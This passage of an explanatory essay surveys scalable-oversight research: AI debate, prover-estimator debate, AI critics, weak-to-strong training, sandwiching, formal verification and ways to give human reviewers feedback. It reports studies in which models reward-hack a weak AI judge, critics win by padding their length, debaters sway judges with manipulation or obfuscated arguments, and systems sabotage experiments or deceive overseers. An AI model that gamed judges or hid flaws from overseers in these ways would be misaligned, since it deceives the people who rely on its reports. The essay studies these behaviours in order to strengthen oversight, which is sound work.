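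Debate of this kind would leave the hard reasoning to AI and give people a question with a quick, clear answer. But many disputes don't end in a fact someone can look up. In a debate about whether two hospitals should merge, the last point in dispute may be how much weight to give patients' longer journeys. The judge would then face a smaller question whose answer is still hard to check.

The results of experiments with human judges have depended a lot on what the judge could see. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about stories they could not read. People answered correctly 60 percent of the time without help, and 88 percent after a debate between AI systems that could quote from the story. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate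 helps less when the judge can see the text, so some of the gain probably came from the quotations. An overseer can usually see the AI system's code or report already, and needs help judging it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without hidden evidence. Its 507 participants judged claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments written by Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and chose again. Some saw a debate, while others questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements. In each group, about half the participants started with a false belief about the subject.

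| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate improved people's judgments, but their accuracy of 57.6 percent was not far above the 50 percent they could get by guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the group with a single adviser, so it had more room to improve. People's confidence after a debate was informative but too high. Those who reported at least 85 on a scale from 0 to 100 were right 75 percent of the time.

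A debater can also win over a judge by means unrelated to the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. The manipulation moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so typical jargon might have less effect. But training debaters to win would select for persuasive tricks in much the same way.

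### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also make an argument so large that nobody can find what is wrong with it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes these *obfuscated arguments*, which came up when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. The dishonest debater picks a smaller claim that would support the wrong answer and has about an even chance of being true, argues for it, and repeats this many times. The argument then probably contains some false claims, but the debater doesn't know which.

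The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent could say the same about a long, correct argument. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 percent chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of two primes that nobody has published. In a slightly more precise version of their example, a dishonest debater arguing that the number is prime picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor between 1 and X, and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. Exactly one of these two claims is false, but an honest opponent would need to know roughly where the smaller factor lies to say which.

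Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *prover-estimator debate* as a solution. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick an estimate she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one a person can judge. For RSA-2048, Bob could give each of the two claims a 50 percent chance. Alice can't show that either estimate is wrong, so her obfuscated argument fails.

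Some correct arguments also fail under this method. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 100 true steps, and Bob gives each a 99 percent chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the conclusion has only a 37 percent chance of being true (0.99¹⁰⁰), and Alice will find it hard to prove that 99 percent is too low. The method therefore requires her to find a *stable* argument, one that small changes in the probabilities would not overturn. For a claim about a program, the argument might rest on enough separate tests that no single one matters much.

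Under these conditions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win, and that an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average with not much more computing power than she has. They corrected an error in the first version of the proof by changing the definition of stability. If no stable argument exists, the method rejects even a true claim. That mistake is safe, but it could make the method useless for some important questions.

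*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens this result with a simpler procedure. Suppose Alice defends a statistical assumption by saying that most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. If she names 66 papers but the majority is really against her, at most 49 of them can be sound and support her, so at least 17 of her claims are false. Bob then has about a one in four chance of finding a false claim if he checks one at random, and about a 95 percent chance if he checks ten. But if she names only 50, a single false claim would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The procedure lets him object that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses.

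This guarantee holds for each question, not only on average like the earlier one. Li and colleagues also prove that no other method that treats human judgment as a black box that returns answers can do substantially better on these problems. To handle more kinds of problem, researchers would need to assume something about how people judge.

Both proofs assume that the judge's final answers are correct. They show how to reduce a large question to a small one, but do not establish whether people answer the small one well. Experts already disagree about whether a given paper is sound and whether it supports the claim.

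### Breaking work into parts

Other proposals split the work without a contest. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Jan Leike and colleagues, describes *recursive reward modeling*. A reward model is an AI model that learns to predict how people would rate a piece of work, and developers use its predictions to train other models. In the recursive version, people first train AI helpers on tasks they can judge, then use those helpers to judge harder ones. To rate a fantasy novel, for example, a person might rely on helpers that summarize the plot, check the grammar and follow each character's development.

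Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried a similar approach on real novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained a model to summarize short passages, then to summarize the summaries, until it had covered the whole book. The people supervising each step didn't have to read the rest of the book. Others who had read the book rated the final summaries. About 5 percent scored 6 out of 7, roughly the average for human-written summaries, and about 15 percent scored 5. Many summaries read more like a list of events than a coherent account, and judges who each see only a small piece of the book can easily miss a theme that develops over twenty chapters.

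Safety research would be harder to split into parts. Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the parts would require disputed judgments, such as how much people can learn about the next real system from an experiment on a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in safety research.

The parts also have to be put back together. Suppose developers run ten experiments to detect whether a model is deceiving them, and each has a 30 percent chance of missing deception. If their failures are independent, all ten would miss it about six times in a million (0.3¹⁰). But if all ten rest on the same assumption about how models behave, and there is a 5 percent chance that this assumption is false and all ten fail as a result, the chance of missing the deception is at least 5 percent. Bowkis and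 colleagues say existing oversight methods have no good way to account for such shared assumptions.

Splitting can also recreate the original problem within a single review if the company lets AI answer the quick factual questions and leaves the judgment calls to the reviewer.

### AI critics

In a simpler method, one AI model looks for flaws in another's work and a person decides whether they are real. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that such critiques helped people find about 50 percent more flaws in summaries. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) tested a critic model on naturally occurring errors in AI-written code. Raters preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63 percent of the time, although the model sometimes invented problems.

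Elasky and colleagues examined when a critic helps a weaker judge, using AI judges and tasks in programming and visual logic that a computer could mark. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without checking it. Letting the two sides reply to each other did not measurably improve on a single critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that a person needs enough skill to check a critic's claims.

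Critics can also help during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using the approval of a weaker AI judge as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between the peak without a critic and the result of training on correct answers.

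The critic needed a constraint too. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer and longer, and it won almost every time because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by capping criticisms at 150 words, which sometimes left too little room to explain a real flaw.

Adding critics helps less if they all miss the same mistakes. Suppose a report contains 100 mistakes and each critic finds 80 percent of them. Two critics would leave about four mistakes if their errors were independent, but 20 if they missed the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A model that criticizes work like its own may share even more of the author's blind spots, and Greenblatt's experience suggests that it may also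 overrate work that only looks finished. As with automatic tests, the human reviewer is left with fewer mistakes, but they are harder to find.

### Training on the cases people can judge

People could also supervise only the cases they can judge and hope that the model applies what it learns to the rest. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested a version of this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured success as

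performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half the gap.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between its supervisor's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80 percent by training GPT-4 to favor its own answer when it disagreed with a label. GPT-4 probably recovered this much because it could already do the tasks and only had to learn which one was intended. But it recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to an overseer's work. Burns and colleagues also warned that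 a strong model may copy human mistakes more easily than a small model's, because it was trained on so much human writing.

Other experiments used correct labels, but only for easy questions. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Peter Hase and colleagues (2024) trained models on easy questions, such as third-grade science, and tested them on hard ones, such as college science. These models usually improved 70 to 100 percent as much on the hard questions as models trained on hard questions did. In such cases, people can leave the hard questions unlabeled and lose little performance.

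If this approach works for overseeing AI, people would keep the cases with good feedback and AI would handle the rest alone, the reverse of what the original argument predicts. People would still have one hard judgment to make, whether good behavior on the easy cases carries over to the rest. Third-grade and college science both have agreed answers, so success there is weak evidence of success on work that has none. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design a better one. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model could predict their results well and still design a bad test.

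AI agents already do research aimed at raising a measure called performance gap recovered. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually invent such measures themselves. A hidden flaw in a measure would then affect all the research that used it.

### Scoring a method without an answer key

Nearly all these experiments used tasks with an answer key, but people need the methods most for tasks without one. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said that a good test task should come from the real world, be too hard for people to judge unaided, and still have some ground truth. These requirements are hard to meet together, because if someone knows the right answer, someone can usually judge the work.

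Kenton and colleagues could see when their model's accuracy peaked only because they had the answers. A developer training a model to write safety plans would have no answer key, and so would not know when to stop training.

The usual compromise is *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model is more capable than non-experts but less reliable than experts. The non-experts supervise or use the model without expert help, and researchers grade the results against the experts' answers. Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam questions and questions about long stories they had little time to read. They scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and higher than people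 without it, but lower than experts.

Sandwiching can compare oversight methods and expose bad ones. If a method can't bring laypeople close to expert level on medical questions, there is little reason to trust it with a system more capable than any doctor. Success is harder to interpret. A method that leads people to the truth and one that leads them to whatever experts believe get the same score wherever the experts are right, and researchers choose their tasks from those areas. The scores would differ only where the experts are wrong, and there the second method would score higher because the answer key would contain the experts' mistakes.

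Bowkis and colleagues suggest research results published after a model's training data ends as another source of answers. Non-experts could use the model to work on the same problem, and researchers could compare the non-experts' conclusion with the published one. This adds real discoveries to the answer key, but only on questions that science has settled.

### Who would check AI safety research?

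AI companies hope to use AI for much of the research on making AI safe, so the choice of oversight method matters there more than anywhere. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research by how people can evaluate it:

- **Measurable targets.** Researchers try to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on programming tests.
- **Ordinary empirical science.** Researchers run experiments and interpret the results. Judging an interpretation takes skill, but it often makes predictions that further experiments can test.
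- **Conceptual work.** Researchers develop ideas they can't yet test, such as an account of how AI might escape human control. They can only think, argue and come to a view.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two. People have a good record of evaluating natural science, and companies that want AI to do biology or improve AI itself have strong commercial reasons to solve the same problems. He worries more about conceptual work, because people have a much weaker record in fields like philosophy, where disagreements can last for centuries. He hopes AI could first run huge numbers of experiments on oversight methods, which would help people evaluate the conceptual work.

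People can also evaluate the process that produced a piece of research instead of the research itself. To judge a textbook on string theory, a reader can check its equations or find out who wrote it and how. Carlsmith points out that researchers rely on evidence about the process with human colleagues, and they usually have good reason to think those colleagues are trying to get things right. They know less about what an AI system is trying to do. They can study how it behaves on work they can check, or examine its internal workings, and then predict how it will behave elsewhere. They would then be judging the system instead of each paper, but this approach, like training on easy cases, depends on behavior generalizing from easy cases to hard ones.

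Carlsmith expects experiments to replace more human judgment than Bowkis and colleagues do. He agrees that combining the evidence into a case for safety is partly conceptual, but he is cautiously optimistic that developers can build AI systems that do research as well as top human experts without major conceptual advances that only argument can test. He initially assumes that the AI systems aren't deliberately deceiving anyone. A deceptive system could undermine the evidence about its own behavior.

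Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks that the hard part of oversight has not yet arrived. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he wrote that people could still understand what current models did by reading records of their actions, even if they needed AI help with long ones. A reviewer who can do this has ground truth, and developers can fix the problems the reviewer finds. Hubinger argues that overseers lose this ground truth when a system is smarter than they are, because its actions may be too complex to follow and its mistakes too subtle to notice. METR's time horizons have grown about tenfold since he wrote this.

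A common reply is that people will never have to oversee such a system alone, since they can use each model they trust to help check a slightly more capable successor. Hubinger accepts that AI should do much of this work, but thinks people will still have to work on the hard problems themselves, partly so that they can tell how well the AI is doing. He also proposes more work on *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw. Because researchers know what the flaw is, they can check whether an oversight method finds it, but they can only do this for flaws they know how to create.

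In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, distinguished problems that company leaders and governments can see and understand from problems that are too obscure for them or fall into a common blind spot. He argued that leaders may hold a system back while they can see an unsolved problem. Once researchers solve all the problems leaders can see, the leaders see no reason to wait, and they release the system with the other problems unsolved.

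Dai concluded that work on visible problems could have little value or even do harm by hastening the release, and that researchers should work more on the invisible ones, including making them easier for leaders to see. His conclusion depends on leaders waiting for the visible problems to be solved. If competition would make them release the system anyway, solving those eight problems makes it safer.

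## Ways to give overseers feedback again

Scalable oversight methods give people an easier question to answer about the same work. Another reply to the original argument is that the work itself may become easier to check. Computers made the sum of two 900-digit numbers trivial to check, and AI may do the same for work that reviewers now take partly on trust. Where it can't, organizations can still arrange for reviewers to learn how good their judgments are.

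### Proofs that a computer checks

Formal verification is the clearest example. A test shows that a program works on the inputs it was run on. In formal verification, someone uses a precise logical language to state a property the program should have (the *specification*), then proves that the program has it for every allowed input. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms each step of the proof.

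Few projects could spare the labor for this. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). That article describes how Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Claude to write proofs for 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs to see whether they crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these tests, for every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and had to fix some libraries before completing the proofs.

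The comparison with seL4 makes the progress look larger than it is. The seL4 team proved that its program does everything in its specification and nothing else, and that it protects data from anyone without permission to read or change it. Claude proved only that the test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, so the library could still give wrong answers.

Nobody has to read the 180 million lines of proofs that Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) explains that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. People only need to trust the checker, which is a small program.

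AI has also produced a computer-checked version of what is probably the longest proof in mathematics, that of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in 24 days. The result is 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

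Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where it had to depart from the published record. The most serious involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step. The theorem is true, but its published proof was wrong, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, and Axiom's team proved it another way. Expert readers had missed the error, much as earlier experts missed the one in Kempe's proof of the four color theorem. Reviewers can therefore also learn from formal verification how well they did, though in this case the feedback came decades late.

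### Does the specification say what people meant?

Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works and that about 600 lines of low-level code are correct. It also doesn't rule out that an attacker could learn secrets by timing the system's responses. People have to judge whether those gaps matter.

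*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) gives a simple example of a bad specification. A program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification says only that the result must not be negative. A program that always returns 0 meets it, so the checker accepts the proof, even though the program returns 0 instead of 7 for the list 5, 3, 7.

Vempaty and colleagues also measured how much a successful check can leave out. They reproduced a published method in which an AI model writes programs in Dafny, a language with its own proof checker. On one set of exercises, the checker accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. Only 5.3 percent of the accepted programs stated any property the result should have, and 1.9 percent referred to a separately written specification.

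The other programs were not necessarily wrong. The method's instructions did not call for such statements, and a property written directly into a program can be good. But someone told only that 99 percent of the programs were "verified" would probably assume the checker had established much more than it had. Vempaty and colleagues' own system accepts only programs that refer to a separate specification, yet 11 percent of the accepted programs on one benchmark and 15 percent on another failed hidden tests.

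A specification is usually far shorter than the proof, so checking it is much less work. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the classification theorem in Lean without its proof. The theorem takes only a few lines, but it depends on definitions of every kind of group on the list, including 26 exceptional ones. A mistake in one definition could turn a flawless proof into a proof of a different theorem. Anyone who wants to rely on Axiom's result has to check definitions like these, but not the 43 million lines.

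Even this smaller task takes effort. The cryptography company Succinct reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that the definitions and theorem statements were harder to write than the proofs. Its staff spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until a person could read them easily. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) also think that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications, although their company sells help with both.

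Sometimes the specification already exists, as when an AI system translates a program into another language and the original program defines what the translation should do. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that automatically derives the specification from the original. AI models used it to produce verified translations of 97 percent of 1,276 statements from a textbook. Most new work has no original from which to derive a specification.

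Formal verification both weakens and strengthens the original argument. Reviewers no longer have to look for the errors that a proof rules out. But a proof checker also gives developers an excellent reward signal for training, so AI will take over more of that work, and people will be left to decide what to prove. They may get little feedback on that decision. Users will quickly notice a program that always returns 0, but a missing security requirement may go unnoticed until an attacker exploits it.

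### Which checks can AI make cheap?

The economist Tom Cunningham expects similar checks to spread to other kinds of work. In *LLM verification* (2025), he predicts that documents will come with a checklist completed by AI models, confirming, for example, that the facts are accurate and the argument is consistent. A model could check a tax return against the tax rules, or a hospital's infection plan against the relevant protocols.

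He distinguishes properties that depend on human judgment from those that don't. Whether a joke is funny depends on what people think of it, so a model that predicts people's reactions well can check it easily. But people's opinions don't determine whether a diet prevents heart disease. AI can therefore easily check that the infection plan follows the protocols, but the hospital has to count infections to find out whether the plan works.

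The boundary is less clear than this suggests. AI can also check many facts about the world easily, because someone has already established them and written them down. The facts that are hard to check are those nobody has found out yet. Human judgment can also take a lot of effort, and Cunningham himself lists the quality of an academic paper among the things that are hard to verify.

By his distinction, a specification is partly easy to check, because the person who wanted the program knows what they meant. An AI system could point out that the specification accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7, and ask whether that is acceptable. Vempaty and colleagues describe a similar existing check, which tests whether a specification accepts answers known to be wrong. AI critics can do the same for an overseer by finding contradictions or broken rules in a safety plan. But better critics will not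 let the overseer find out any sooner whether the plan will keep a more capable system safe, because that is a question about the world.

### Recording judgments and scoring them later

When only later events can settle a question, reviewers can prepare to learn from the outcome by writing down, at the time of the decision, what they expect to happen, by when, how likely it is, and how someone will judge whether it happened. Weather forecasters and the volunteers in the intelligence tournament worked this way, and both groups were well calibrated.

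Memory is a poor substitute for a written record. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. When later asked to recall their estimates, the students tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A reviewer who relies on memory may therefore see no need to improve.

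A written forecast takes only a few minutes, but the reviewer still has to wait for the outcome. Someone who oversees AI research could get feedback sooner by also predicting the result of each experiment before it runs. Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed in 2019 that social scientists routinely collect such predictions. They also set up a website for them. A score on one experiment shows whether the reviewer understands the experiments, though not whether the whole line of research is worthwhile.

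This feedback covers only experiments that someone runs. To learn about rejected proposals, a laboratory would have to run a few of them, chosen at random. If it rejects 50 proposals and runs five, it spends money on five experiments its reviewers advised against, but it can then find out whether rejected proposals do worse than approved ones.

Past reviews can also be scored. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a proposal by Chan and colleagues that AI companies trace defects back to the human and automated reviews that missed them. The results come late and leave out defects that nobody has found.

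### Planting cases with known answers

Airports give baggage screeners much faster feedback. Software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The machine tells screeners it was a test if they report the image, and shows them what they missed if they don't. Without these tests, screeners might go years without seeing a bomb, and would not learn at the time if they had missed one.

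Experiments suggest why this could help. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had shown that people often miss rare items, and in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007) they tried several remedies. Most did not work, but people kept looking more carefully for rare items if they had occasional short practice sessions in which the items were common and they learned whether each answer was right. The participants were laboratory volunteers, not working screeners.

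A software company could do the same for code reviewers. In the earlier example, 924 programs passed the automatic tests, and 24 of them still had faults. The reviewer catches 40 percent of these faults, or 9.6 on average, and doesn't learn about the other 14.4. If the company mixed in 50 programs with planted security flaws, the share of faulty programs would rise from 2.6 to 7.6 percent, so the reviewer would have more reason to stay alert. The reviewer catches only 30 percent of the faults that the tests can't detect, such as security flaws, so they would find about 15 of the 50 planted flaws and then learn about the other 35.

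Planting flaws adds about 5 percent to the reading, and the company must make sure it never releases one. Planted cases also show only how well people catch flaws that somebody thought to plant. American airports were already inserting images of threats in X-ray scans in 2015. That year, according to ABC News, undercover investigators got mock explosives and banned weapons through security in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests also involved body scans and pat-downs, so they don't measure X-ray reading alone, but they show that a checkpoint can fail badly even when it uses planted images.

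Chan and colleagues extend the idea to AI research in their proposal for *oversight red-teaming*. A company would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments, then see whether its own safeguards catch the sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this mostly tests automated safeguards, not the people who work with them. The company could also record which cases reached a person and what that person decided.

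### Giving people some of the automated cases

At the insurance desk with 1,000 judgments a month, AI took over the 600 whose results arrive the next day. The company could give a random 5 percent of these, or 30 a month, back to its staff. They would make these judgments without seeing the AI's answer, state how confident they are, and learn the result the next day. The company could still use the AI's answer for the customer.

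The sample has to be random. If the AI system returned only the cases it found difficult, overseers might score low because those cases were harder rather than because they had lost skill.

Suppose one reviewer is out of practice and now gets 70 percent of such cases right, but still reports 80 percent confidence. To distinguish the two figures by the usual standard of two standard errors, the company needs

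n = (2/0.10)² × 0.70 × 0.30 = 84 scored cases.

At 30 cases a month, that takes about three months if one reviewer judges them all, or 28 months if ten people share them. These are minimums, because with only 84 cases the company will miss the gap by chance about half the time. To detect it four times in five, the company needs about 170 cases, which takes nearly six months with one reviewer. The extra work is modest, since 30 cases add 7.5 percent to the 400 that people already judge.

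But this measures calibration only on the easy cases. All 84 come from the quick judgments that AI took over, not from the 300 that take up to a year or the 100 that never get a result. Calibration carries over only modestly from one task to another, so a reviewer could score perfectly on the returned cases and still be badly overconfident about the rest. Returning more of the quick cases would make the estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show how well calibrated the reviewer is on the others.

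The company can learn a little about the 100 unscored judgments by having two people make each one independently. If the judgments are yes-or-no and the two people disagree on 30, at least 30 of their 200 answers are wrong, an error rate of at least 15 percent. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe such an exercise at a real insurance company. Executives expected two underwriters' premiums for the same customer to differ by about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent. Agreement proves much less, because both people may make the same mistake.

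Aviation already has something like returned cases. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. This mainly gives pilots practice at the controls, a skill that the pilots in Casner's study had kept. Airlines would do better to also have pilots navigate without the computer.

### Practice in simulators

Simulators let people practice rare or dangerous cases and see the results immediately. *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (David Cook and colleagues, 2011) combined 609 studies of medical training. Compared with no training, simulation improved how well people carried out procedures by about 1.1 standard deviations. The effect on patients was about half as large, though still substantial.

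People can also learn the simulator's scenarios instead of the general skill. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested airline pilots on emergencies they had all practiced. The pilots did well when an emergency happened as it had in training, but many responded slowly or wrongly when the same kind of emergency came as a surprise.

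A simulator for AI overseers could replay past incidents, or present research proposals from a few years ago whose results are now known. Someone has to prepare each case and remove hints about the outcome, and experienced reviewers may remember what happened. The cases also go out of date quickly, because a reviewer who learns the typical mistakes of this year's AI models may be practicing for mistakes that next year's models no longer make. Like planted cases, old cases include only questions that somebody has already answered.

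### Testing whether people understand the work

Some organizations have begun to ask for evidence that people understand work done by AI. They can test this understanding before the outcome of the work is known. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* for companies that use AI to develop AI. They argue that AI may produce too much for people to oversee long before its output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They cite Anthropic's report that, as of August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work. A person still approved that work, but could do so without understanding it.

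An audit would work like the oral examination for a doctorate:

1. Independent auditors choose an important contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model.
2. The people responsible explain it without help from AI. As a group, they need a thorough understanding of its design, what it does and how they made it, and a good knowledge of its main findings. They don't have to explain why the AI model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do that.
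3. If they fail, they stop developing it, and the company holds back any release that depends on it until they pass.
4. If a team fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release its work, and the company withdraws releases that are already out.

A small sample could reveal a widespread problem. If people don't understand a fifth of their contributions and the auditors examine ten at random, the auditors have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check AI output more carefully if they may have to explain it. They cite a 1996 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions worked harder to verify them and showed less automation bias.

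Such an audit gives quick feedback on understanding, but not on judgment. A researcher could explain every detail of a safety experiment and still be wrong about what it shows. The auditors would have no known answer to check that conclusion against either. A company in a close race may also hesitate to give outsiders the power to stop its work.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is already trying a milder version. Its committee says in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI makes it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. For 2027, STOC limits authors to five submissions each, tells reviewers who the authors are and makes all submissions public. Authors and reviewers may use AI but have to disclose how.

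Each paper also needs a video of an author explaining it. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and at least one author must appear in it. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. A video is a weaker test than an audit, because an author can rehearse it, use AI to prepare it and avoid questions.

Submissions have risen despite the limit of five papers, though they might have risen more without it. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, but its public list shows 1,665. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or about six to eight hours per person if the committee's 99 members divided the videos among themselves. The committee calls the rules experiments and will not announce its decisions until February 2027.

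Overseers also need to know whether their corrections have any effect. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months following eight university tutors who oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week and commented on what the assistant had done wrong. The tutors found the work repetitive, felt cut off from the students, and could not see whether their comments changed anything.

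Halfway through the study, Faas and colleagues began to redesign the software with the tutors' help. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to review, which made the work more interesting, and sharing examples gave them a sense of working together. But the tutors remained unsure whether their comments mattered. The comments changed the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them affect students. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for the missing connection between tutors' comments and changes to the assistant. With only eight tutors at one university, the study can't show how common this problem is, but the university could easily test a remedy by showing each tutor how the assistant answers the same question before and after their correction.
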